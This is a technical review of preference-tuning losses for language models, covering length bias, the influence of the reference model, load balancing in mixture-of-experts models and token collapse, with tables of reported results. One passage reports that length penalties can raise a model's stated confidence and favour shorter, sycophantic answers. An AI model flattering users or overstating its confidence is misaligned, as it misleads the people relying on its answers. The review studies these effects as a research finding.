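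Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) change the loss differently in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, ADPO, splits each answer into segments, applies the log-sigmoid to each pair of segments and adds up the results. They distinguish an answer's length in tokens from its feedback length, the number of separate comparisons, which is always one in DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ADPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 45.8%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO.

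ADPO does not fix length bias, though. If it splits the 300-token and the 100-token answer into 100 segments each, each segment has three tokens in the longer answer and one in the shorter. A uniform rise of 0.02 nats per token then still widens the gap between each pair of segments by 0.04 nats, or 4 nats in total.

### Estimating the bias from the labels

R-DPO requires the developer to choose the size of the penalty. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO (Bias-Adjusted DPO), estimates the bias during training instead. Its loss is

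$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l + \theta(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the declared attribute and 0 otherwise. For length, an answer has the attribute if it is at least 1.5 times as long as its partner. The parameter $\theta$ measures how strongly the annotators favour the attribute, and training adjusts it together with the model. With $\theta$ at 0.8, a pair in which the much longer answer won starts with a weight of 0.31, and a pair in which the much shorter one won starts with 0.69. When neither answer is much longer, the loss is the same as DPO's.

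Ferrara and colleagues tested the methods on MultiPref with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using three random seeds for each. They measured length and how accurately the implicit reward predicted held-out labels. The gap in the table is the accuracy on pairs with very different lengths minus the accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A large positive gap suggests that the model relies on length.

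| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha$ = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |

R-DPO removed most of the added length, but its gap became negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as an inverted bias that favours the shorter answer. SamPO made the small model's answers longer than DPO did, as it had on TL;DR, but at 8 billion parameters the difference from DPO was within the noise. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap.

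Raising the length penalty $\alpha$ to 0.02, a value from earlier work, made the small model worse. R-DPO cut its answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before tuning, and a reward model rated them below the SFT model's answers. The tuned model's implicit reward was higher for the shorter answer in about two-thirds of pairs. This may be because the penalty gives more initial weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. When the two answers differ by 200 tokens, such a pair starts with 55 times the weight of a pair in which the longer answer won. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, the ratio is less than 3.

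In separate runs on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO learned little apart from length. Its implicit reward predicted 64% of the labels when the two answers differed greatly in length but only 52% otherwise, barely better than guessing. After BA-DPO, the accuracies were 53% and 52%. A near-zero gap between them therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to recognise quality.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels don't determine how much of the preference for length is a bias. Lowering $\theta$ and raising the model's own reward for longer answers by the same amount leaves the predicted probability of every label unchanged. Annotators who all share a bias towards length produce the same data as unbiased annotators judging answers that really do improve with length.

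In practice, the starting point and the learning rates determine the split. Training begins with $\theta$ at zero and the model equal to the reference, and $\theta$ has a much higher learning rate, so it absorbs most of the shared preference before the model can. BA-DPO therefore treats the reference model's habits as neutral. This makes sense if those habits are acceptable, but it would also make it harder for a model whose answers started out too short to learn to write longer ones.

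### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer is better when the extra text supplies something the question needs, such as a missing step or an important exception. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes this from padding by testing judge models on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer only adds filler. In the second, the shorter answer is a truncated version of a complete one. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the unpadded ones, with a score of −0.12. All four, including those that favoured padding, usually recognised the complete answer in the second kind of pair, with accuracies between 88% and 100%.

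Ordinary benchmark answers do not come in such controlled pairs, so the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues, uses a regression to predict the judge's choices from several factors, including the difference in length. It then calculates the win rate with the length term removed. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression estimates that longer answers added 0.5 to that figure. Subtracting the 0.5 leaves −0.09, a win rate of 48%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports that the correction brings AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's and makes them harder to manipulate through verbosity.

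Lu and colleagues found that updating the reference model during DPO raised the raw win rate from 10.7% to 12.2% but lowered the length-corrected rate from 15.0% to 14.2%. The answers also grew by 28 tokens, so the judge's preference for longer answers probably explains the apparent gain.

Like the preference labels, the length correction doesn't separate length from useful information. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the regression may attribute part of that gain to length and remove it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes other work that splits a win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. That work attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the amount of information. Its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids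 estimating how the model would do at a length it never writes, but it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a shorter answer.

### When the pressure moves to another habit

Penalising length can strengthen another shortcut, such as formatting. R-DPO with $\alpha$ at 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens, but after adjusting for length, 70% of its answers used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. The annotators favoured formatting about as strongly as length, so formatting still helped predict their labels once the penalty had ruled out longer answers.

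BA-DPO also has this problem if the developer overlooks an attribute. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on a dataset with two artificial biases towards signatures with certain kinds of names. When they declared both biases, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. When they declared only one, in a run with a single seed, it removed just 28% of that bias and almost none of the other.

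*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Its main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward model. The experiment used three length penalties, measured in points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

| Penalty | Average length in tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence |
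|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The largest penalty shortened answers by a sixth without affecting the multiple-choice score. But the model got many more open-ended trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence rose. Without a penalty, accuracy and stated confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause either change.

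Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which add length and which reward models already tend to score lower. They did not test this explanation directly. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy under the largest penalty. They extend part of their theory to DPO, but this experiment does not show that R-DPO would make a model overconfident.

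Shorter answers may also be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

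These side effects are easy to miss when a developer tests a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The correction's effect depends on what the model writes after tuning. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the model's own answers but does not report changes in confidence, sycophancy or formatting. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had shifted elsewhere.

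## What the starting model changes

Before preference tuning, the starting model gives one answer in each pair a higher probability, and in nearly half of the pairs that may be the rejected answer. DPO seldom reverses this order. The starting model's size and architecture also matter, apart from whether the chosen answers are better than its own. Among the preference losses, SimPO did worst on one model size and best on another, and a DPO recipe that worked on an ordinary model lowered the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model.

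### Pairs that start in the wrong order

The reference gap of a pair is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, both under the reference model. Yang and colleagues point out that the RLHF optimum ranks a pair correctly only if this gap satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) \;>\; -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the earlier example, beta is 0.1 and the reward gap is 2, so the threshold is −20 nats. The pair that starts at −30 is below this threshold, so it fails the condition and ends at −10.

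In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Angelica Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculate how low the DPO loss must fall before the model correctly ranks a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly. If the rejected answer starts $c$ nats ahead, the two answers become equally likely at a margin of $\beta c$, where the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The table uses a beta of 0.1 and also shows the weight that DPO still gives the pair at that point.

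| Rejected answer's initial lead | Loss when the answers draw level | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The pairs that need the largest correction therefore get the weakest push towards the end of it.

In practice, most pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly stay in the wrong order. Angelica Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the HH conversations, with three seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. The ranking improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

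They also tested four released chat models on ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. All four scored between 40% and 42%, which is worse than guessing. Length probably explains much of this, because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability and chosen answers tend to be longer. Averaging the log-probability per token raised the models' scores to 53% or 54%.

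### How often the optimum itself is wrong

Yang and colleagues measured reference gaps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found that 45.5% of the pairs fail their condition at a beta of 0.1. The reference gaps have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward gap divided by beta averages 0.20 nats. Given these figures, even perfect training would leave the starting model's ranking of nearly every pair unchanged.

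That average looks too small, though. It implies a reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that judges would pick the chosen answer 50.5% of the time. The rewards may come from a reward model whose scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If every pair instead had a reward gap of 2, and the reference gaps followed a normal distribution, about 30% of the pairs would fail.

Angelica Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation for their four chat models on a different dataset, treating a unanimous preference as almost certain. For the median beta, they found that a perfectly trained model would rank only 1% to 7% of the pairs wrongly. The two estimates probably differ so much because they assume very different reward gaps. If the lower estimate is closer to the truth, most of the wrong rankings in real models come from training that stops far short of the optimum.

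### Where DPO and RLHF are supposed to diverge

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if every pair satisfies the condition. Their main argument is that the fault lies in the step of DPO's derivation that substitutes the RLHF optimum into the Bradley-Terry model. They say this step is valid only if the optimum ranks the pair as people do.

However, the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the reward gap, which equals beta times the change from the reference gap to the optimal gap. In the example above, the gap moves from −30 to −10 nats, a change of 20, and 0.1 times 20 gives the reward gap of 2. The sign of the final gap does not affect this result. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix and apply their claim instead to a later step, the minimisation of the loss. They argue that DPO always increases the gap, whereas the gap at the RLHF optimum can be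 negative.

Their proof of this uses a different assumption about the labels in each half. For pairs that satisfy the condition, they assume the labels reflect the true preference probabilities, so 88% of them favour the chosen answer when the reward gap is 2. For pairs that fail the condition, they assume every label favours the chosen answer. The next table applies both assumptions to both kinds of pair, again with beta at 0.1.

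| Reference gap | RLHF optimum for a reward gap of 2 | DPO optimum, 88% of labels favour the chosen answer | DPO optimum, all labels favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 nats (fails) | −10 | −10 | no finite optimum |
| +5 nats (satisfies) | +25 | +25 | no finite optimum |

Whether the two methods agree depends on the labels, not the reference gap. With mixed labels, DPO would even discourage the correct ranking of the first pair, because its average loss is 0.365 at the optimum and would rise to 0.406 if the model gave the two answers equal probability.

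DPO therefore inherits this problem from the RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off RLHF makes is explicit in its objective, and that developers can respond by changing beta or improving the reward model. Developers can change beta in DPO too, but they would see no sign in its loss curve that they should.

Most real pairs have only one label, so the last column of the table is the realistic case, and in that case DPO has no wrong optimum. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however negative its reference gap, and the weight shrinks only as the pair improves. This contradicts Yang and colleagues, who argue that a pair can still get stuck because its gradient vanishes. Pairs with a very negative reference gap do improve, but so slowly that a training run of normal length ends before the model ranks them correctly.

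### Whether the order matters

If a model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, that is weak evidence that the model is bad. The order often reflects the lengths of the answers, and the model almost never writes either answer word for word.

Angelica Chen and colleagues tested how ranking accuracy relates to the quality of a model's text. They followed Pythia 2.8B through a DPO run and also trained versions in which they multiplied the reference gap in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 removes the reference model from the loss. A judge model then compared each version's answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's. While the weights were still close to those of the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.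 Forcing more pairs into the right order can therefore make a model's own answers worse, and the reference model seems to protect against this.

### Weakening the reference model

The simplest way to reduce the reference model's influence is to lower beta. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 30 nats higher than the preferred one, training corrects the order once the pair's loss falls below 0.554 at a beta of 0.01, but only below 0.049 at a beta of 0.1. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that lowering beta generally improved DPO on two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, but only up to a point.

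A better reference model helps less than one might expect. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) compares three reference models based on Llama-3-8B. Even the strongest, already tuned with SimPO, gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

HyPO, a method from Yuan, Yu and colleagues, replaces every negative reference gap with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. Suppose beta is 1, the reference gap is −3 and training has moved the model's own gap to −1. DPO computes a margin of 2 and gives the pair a weight of 0.12, although the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. HyPO computes a margin of −1 and gives the pair a weight of 0.73. Yuan, Yu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

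Yang and colleagues instead subtract an extra term from DPO's margin:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

They call the method Constrained Preference Optimization, which is different from the older contrastive method also abbreviated CPO. Taken literally, the formula cannot work as intended on whole answers. An answer with a log-probability of −100 nats contributes about $10^{43}$, so every pair's weight would stay at 1 and the value of $\gamma$ would not matter. But in their tests, raising $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20 increased the length-corrected win rate from 26.3% to 32.6%, so the code presumably rescales the probabilities, for instance by length.

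To test their theory, they made the reference model worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran preference tuning on the rest with the labels unchanged. The last two columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data used to worsen the model | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
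| none | 45.5% | – | 34.0% |
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The constrained loss beat DPO by 8 to 12 points on the worsened models, but by only 1.5 points in the main experiment, which used an undamaged model and a different judge. This suggests that the constrained loss helps more when the starting model is bad.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the reference gap itself, because the worsened model served as both the reference and the starting point. A model that has just learned to write bad answers would probably do worse under any loss, and each further step left less data for preference tuning. Scores under the constrained loss also fell by 6 to 10 points, so it was less robust than Yang and colleagues suggest. A cleaner test would start every run from the same model and change only the reference.

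They also tried setting negative reference gaps to zero, as HyPO does, and reached 23.9%, about ten points below their own loss. This need not contradict the HyPO results, because there is no score from the same judge for plain DPO on the undamaged model to show whether clipping the gaps improved on DPO.

### The same losses on four sizes of model

Li's comparison of algorithms gives the most direct evidence on model size. All the starting models were instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the GSM8K training problems, while SFT used the reference solutions. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems each model solved. SGRPO is a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

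| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The last two of the eight methods, GSPO and CISPO, also use reinforcement learning. CISPO failed outright, with 0.2% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion.

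Among the methods that Li ran at both sizes, the ranking at 7 billion parameters is almost the reverse of the ranking at 1.5 billion. SFT falls from first to last, and SimPO rises from last to first. But these scores also depend on whether an answer follows the expected format. This effect is large at 3 billion parameters, where scores dip unexpectedly. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% when the scoring program requires that format and 62.9% when it accepts others. The original DPO run at that size raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%, so the scoring rule determines whether DPO appears to have helped slightly or done serious damage.

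The two rules also disagree about the ranking at 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth place. Li interprets its higher strict score as a sign of unusually good formatting. But perfectly formatted answers should score the same under both rules, so the model may instead keep writing after its answer, and the flexible rule may pick up a later number. SimPO's better score is 0.8 points above DPO's better score, which is less than the sampling error of about one point on 1,319 problems.

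The results at 7 billion parameters also come from single runs. A default setting in the training software gave every seed the same data order, so repeated runs produced identical models. Li found the bug and repeated the main runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but not those at 7 billion. In the new runs, SimPO's average dropped from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%.

Li also trained the largest models differently. In the main comparison, Li updated all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results for SFT, DPO and SimPO, which suggests that LoRA did not cause the reversal. This evidence is not very strong, because formatting dominated the scores at that size.

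SimPO's poor results on small models may come partly from its settings. Li ran it with a target margin of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, far below the usual beta of 2.0 to 2.5. To reach the target at a beta of 0.1, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token would have to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 nats, a factor of about 150 per token. At a beta of 2, 0.25 nats would be enough. At 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient hardly falls as the gap between its answers grows, so SimPO keeps pushing apart answers that it has already separated. This could damage a small model more than a large one, but no run tested it.

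### Twenty variants against plain DPO

In the second part of the study, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPO-Positive at 53.6%. APO scored 48.1% and SimPO 38.2%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO.

ORPO's lead has a p-value of 0.013 and DPO-Positive's has one of 0.019, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. If each comparison had appeared alone in a separate paper, both papers could have reported a significant gain. Correcting for 19 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0026, which neither lead meets.

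The variants may still differ in quality. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five runs each, a variant with a similar spread would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass the stricter threshold. Li says the design could detect differences of about one point, which looks far too optimistic. The results also contain an unexplained inconsistency, since 12 of the 20 variants reportedly ended with identical losses under all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds.

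The leading methods, ORPO and DPO-Positive, both help keep the chosen answer's probability from falling, which is especially important in mathematics. Nobody predicted this pattern in advance, so it justifies another test but isn't yet a finding.

The choice of loss made almost no difference outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of the methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems. On three tests of general reasoning, no method's average differed from the untrained model's by more than 0.29 points. This is weak evidence that the losses are interchangeable, because training that hardly changes general reasoning scores cannot reveal much difference between losses on those tests.

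Li also used self-generated pairs from a single subject, which leaves out the situations where the loss had the largest effects in earlier experiments, such as training on revised answers from a much stronger model. Li ran each variant with default settings, but Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately and also found none that clearly beat DPO, so the lack of tuning probably doesn't fully explain Li's result.

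### What a reported gain can show

A paper that introduces a new loss often tests it on one or two starting models. Li's results suggest that a gain at one model size may not carry over to another, and that it may depend on the scoring rule. The differences between losses can also be small. In Yang and colleagues' main results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their constrained loss reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. In a later table, the same loss at the same setting scores 34.0%. That increase is about five times the loss's original lead over DPO, and it came with a different judge model and answers about a tenth shorter on average.

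The most useful evidence for a new loss would come from training runs with several seeds and more than one model size, with DPO tuned as carefully as the new method. Even then, the result would apply mainly to similar data. HyPO's 41.2% improvement is too large to dismiss as noise between seeds, but it is an average over chat benchmarks and gives little evidence about performance on mathematics or refusals.

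### Load balancing in a mixture of experts

In an ordinary, dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. AMD's Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion for each token. In 26 of its 27 layers, the router picks 6 of 64 experts, and two more experts process every token.

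Without correction, a router may overuse some experts and neglect others. Instella-MoE counters this mainly with a bias for each expert, which the training software adds to the router's score when choosing the six experts. After every update, the software adjusts the biases to make the load more even. A small extra loss term also discourages uneven use.

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) first applied DPO with both mechanisms still on. The run converged, but the model did worse on benchmarks than it had after SFT. The same recipe had not caused a drop on a dense model. They then compared the SFT model's routing with that of two DPO runs, which were identical except that one had both mechanisms switched off.

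| Load balancing during DPO | Tokens whose top expert changed | Overlap between the sets of six experts |
|---|---|---|
| On | 54% | 0.42 |
| Off | 5% | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 0.42 means about three and a half of the six experts stayed the same.

The learning rates may explain this. The biases move in steps of about 0.001. The peak learning rate during pretraining was 0.0004, so the biases and the other weights could change at comparable speeds. DPO used a learning rate of 0.00000008, so the bias step was 12,500 times the learning rate. Over the roughly 440 updates of the DPO stage, a bias could shift by up to 0.44 while an ordinary weight could hardly move, which gave the experts little chance to adapt to the new tokens they received.

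DPO's loss might not reveal such damage, for the same reason it can miss likelihood displacement. But the preference gradient doesn't cause this damage, so an anchored loss might detect the fall in likelihood but not be able to stop it.

With load balancing off, DPO raised Instella-MoE's average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 48.7 to 53.4, but its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 81.5 to 77.1. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is dense, had nearly the same IFEval drop between SFT and DPO, from 81.9 to 77.3. Instella-MoE used the preference data made for the Olmo model, so the data or the method probably caused the drop rather than the experts.

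Liu and colleagues do not say how far accuracy fell in the failed run. They also switched off both mechanisms at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the biases from that of the extra loss term. The step sizes suggest that the biases were responsible, because they can move quickly however low the learning rate is.

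## Collapse onto a single token while ranking scores improve

Preference tuning can destroy a model's ability to write while its ranking scores keep improving. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers to each of 5,383 driving prompts. On 600 lists of answers it had not seen, the model gave the best answer the highest score 99.5% of the time and put over 94% of answer pairs in the right order. But 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated "textt", a fragment that the pretrained model hardly ever uses.

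The run took 504 updates, or three passes through the data. For a list of $K$ answers, ordered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta s_j}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares the best answer with the other three, then the second with the remaining two, then the third with the last. Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. With only two answers, the loss is SimPO without the target margin. Beta was 0.12 for most lists.

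### A shift shared by good and bad answers

Li and colleagues ran the pretrained and the tuned model on the same rejected answers and split the change in each final hidden vector, from which the model scores the next token, into two parts:

$$\Delta h_t = \bar{b} + r_t$$

The first part, $\bar{b}$, is the average change over all positions and answers, called the common-mode offset. The second, $r_t$, is whatever remains at position $t$. The average describes individual answers well. In the six runs checked, the change on a single answer typically had a cosine above 0.97 with the overall average. The cosine between the changes on chosen and rejected answers ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

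A loss on score differences barely changes under such a shift. Suppose the pretrained model gives "textt" a log-probability of −20 nats at every position, and the shift raises its raw score by 35 nats without changing any other raw score. "textt" is now 15 nats more likely than all the other tokens combined, so every other token's log-probability falls by 15 nats. If the chosen answer averaged −1 nat per token and the rejected one −3, they now average −16 and −18. The gap is still 2 nats, so the loss hasn't changed, but the model will write almost nothing except "textt".

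In a real model, the effect varies a little between contexts, so the shift changes the gap slightly. To measure this change, Li and colleagues added the shift from each tuned model to the hidden vectors of its pretrained version. The table gives the resulting changes in nats per token.

| Tuned model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average size of the change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving lists (collapsed) | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
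| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback (collapsed) | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, DPO (healthy) | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.03 |

The ranking loss doesn't stop the shift, and it also seems to make the shift grow. It pushes strongly against the rejected answers, and favouring a token that appears in none of them makes them all less likely at once. Plain imitation of the chosen answers, which lacks this push, also produced a shared shift, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. The shift makes the chosen answers less likely too, but the position-specific part of the change can offset this. In the driving run, the shift alone would have lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 65 nats per token, but it fell by only 21. Together, the two parts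 can therefore widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, even though the shift alone hardly affects it. This explanation is an inference from the figures, but it fits the experiments below.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) follow Raina and colleagues in arguing that DPO roughly adds one fixed vector to the hidden states. Such a vector should widen the gap, as the movement of the hidden vector did in the one-word experiments, but the shared shift in the collapsed models had a cosine of at most 0.16 with the direction that widens the gap fastest.

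### When the bonus exceeds the model's own preference

The output layer converts the shift into a fixed change in each token's logit, equal to the inner product of the shift with that token's output vector. A token overtakes the pretrained model's top token at a position when its logit gains enough on the top token's to exceed the original gap between them. Li and colleagues call the ratio of this relative gain to the original gap the dose, so the threshold is a dose of 1.

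On UltraFeedback, the favourite's median lead over the token that eventually won was 17.5 nats, which made it about 40 million times as likely. A relative bonus of 10 nats still leaves the eventual winner about 1,800 times less likely than the favourite, so it would almost never appear in a sample. A bonus of 20 nats makes it 12 times as likely as the favourite. This helps explain why collapse looks sudden. In seven of the nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the winning token went from leading at under 10% of positions to leading at most of them within 100 updates.

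The threshold would follow from arithmetic if the shift were the only change, but it held even in the tuned models, which also contain the position-specific changes. In 510 training snapshots, the token never led at more than half of the positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 did not guarantee collapse, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose for the ordinary word piece "e" reached 2.75, but "e" led at only 29% of positions and the model's samples stayed nearly as fluent as before.

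The token the model collapses onto is often a rare one. The same shift raises the logits of tokens with long output vectors more, and in many models the longest vectors belong to tokens that hardly occur in ordinary text. The squeezing effect, by contrast, favours tokens that were already likely.

### Isolating, hiding, injecting and removing the shift

Li and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the collapse in four ways.

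They first isolated the shift by adding either it or the position-specific changes to the pretrained model's hidden vectors. The shift alone made the winning token the top prediction at nearly every position of the rejected answers, more often than in the tuned model. The position-specific changes alone rarely did.

During training, the second test subtracted the current shift from the hidden vectors before scoring the rejected answers, so that a larger shift could no longer lower those scores. In the Llama-2 driving run, most of the shift remained, but it no longer pointed towards any token and the model did not collapse. This is the best evidence that the push against rejected answers directs the shift towards a token.

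Next they injected the shift into a pretrained model that had no preference tuning, and it produced mostly "textt" on every held-out prompt. Half the shift was enough to make "textt" the top token at nearly all positions of the rejected answers, but a quarter was not. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When they removed the part of the shift that pointed towards "textt", the model collapsed onto a different token.

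Finally, they removed the shift's bonuses from the collapsed model while it was writing answers to 60 held-out prompts.

| Bonuses removed | Degenerate samples | Chosen answers, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | −13.4 |
| only that of "textt" | 22% | −8.7 |
| the eight largest | 65% | −7.2 |
| half of every bonus | 0% | −4.7 |
| all of every bonus | 7% | −5.3 |

Removing only the bonus for "textt" made the model repeat a rare Cyrillic token instead, so banning the repeated token is not a reliable fix. The repaired model wrote normal text but not in the training data's answer format; it had learned to rank answers in that format without learning to write them.

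These tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse in the driving run. They give less information about how often ordinary preference tuning produces a shift that large.

### How far each loss keeps pushing

Once the scaled margin between two answers reaches 5, a logistic loss barely pushes them further apart. Li and colleagues treat this margin as the stopping point, convert it into nats per token, and call the result the loss's demand. In the formulas below, $n$ is the average answer length, which is 182 tokens in their UltraFeedback pairs.

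| Loss | Formula | Stopping margin per token | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, $\beta$ = 0.12 | $5/\beta$ | 42 nats | about $10^{18}$ |
| SimPO, $\beta$ = 2.5, $\gamma$ = 1 | $(5+\gamma)/\beta$ | 2.4 nats | 11 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | $5/(\beta n)$ | 0.3 nats | 1.3 |

For DPO, these figures measure the change relative to the reference model. DPO's stopping margin is small because it sums over tokens. The per-token ranking loss keeps widening the gap until it is more than twice the pretrained model's typical margin for its top token, which was 17.5 nats.

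The next table compares the losses on UltraFeedback pairs. A dose above 1 means the shift has passed the threshold. The last column shows how often a separate reward model scored the tuned model's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Passes through the data | Dose | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
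| The same with a reference model | 3 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 3 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
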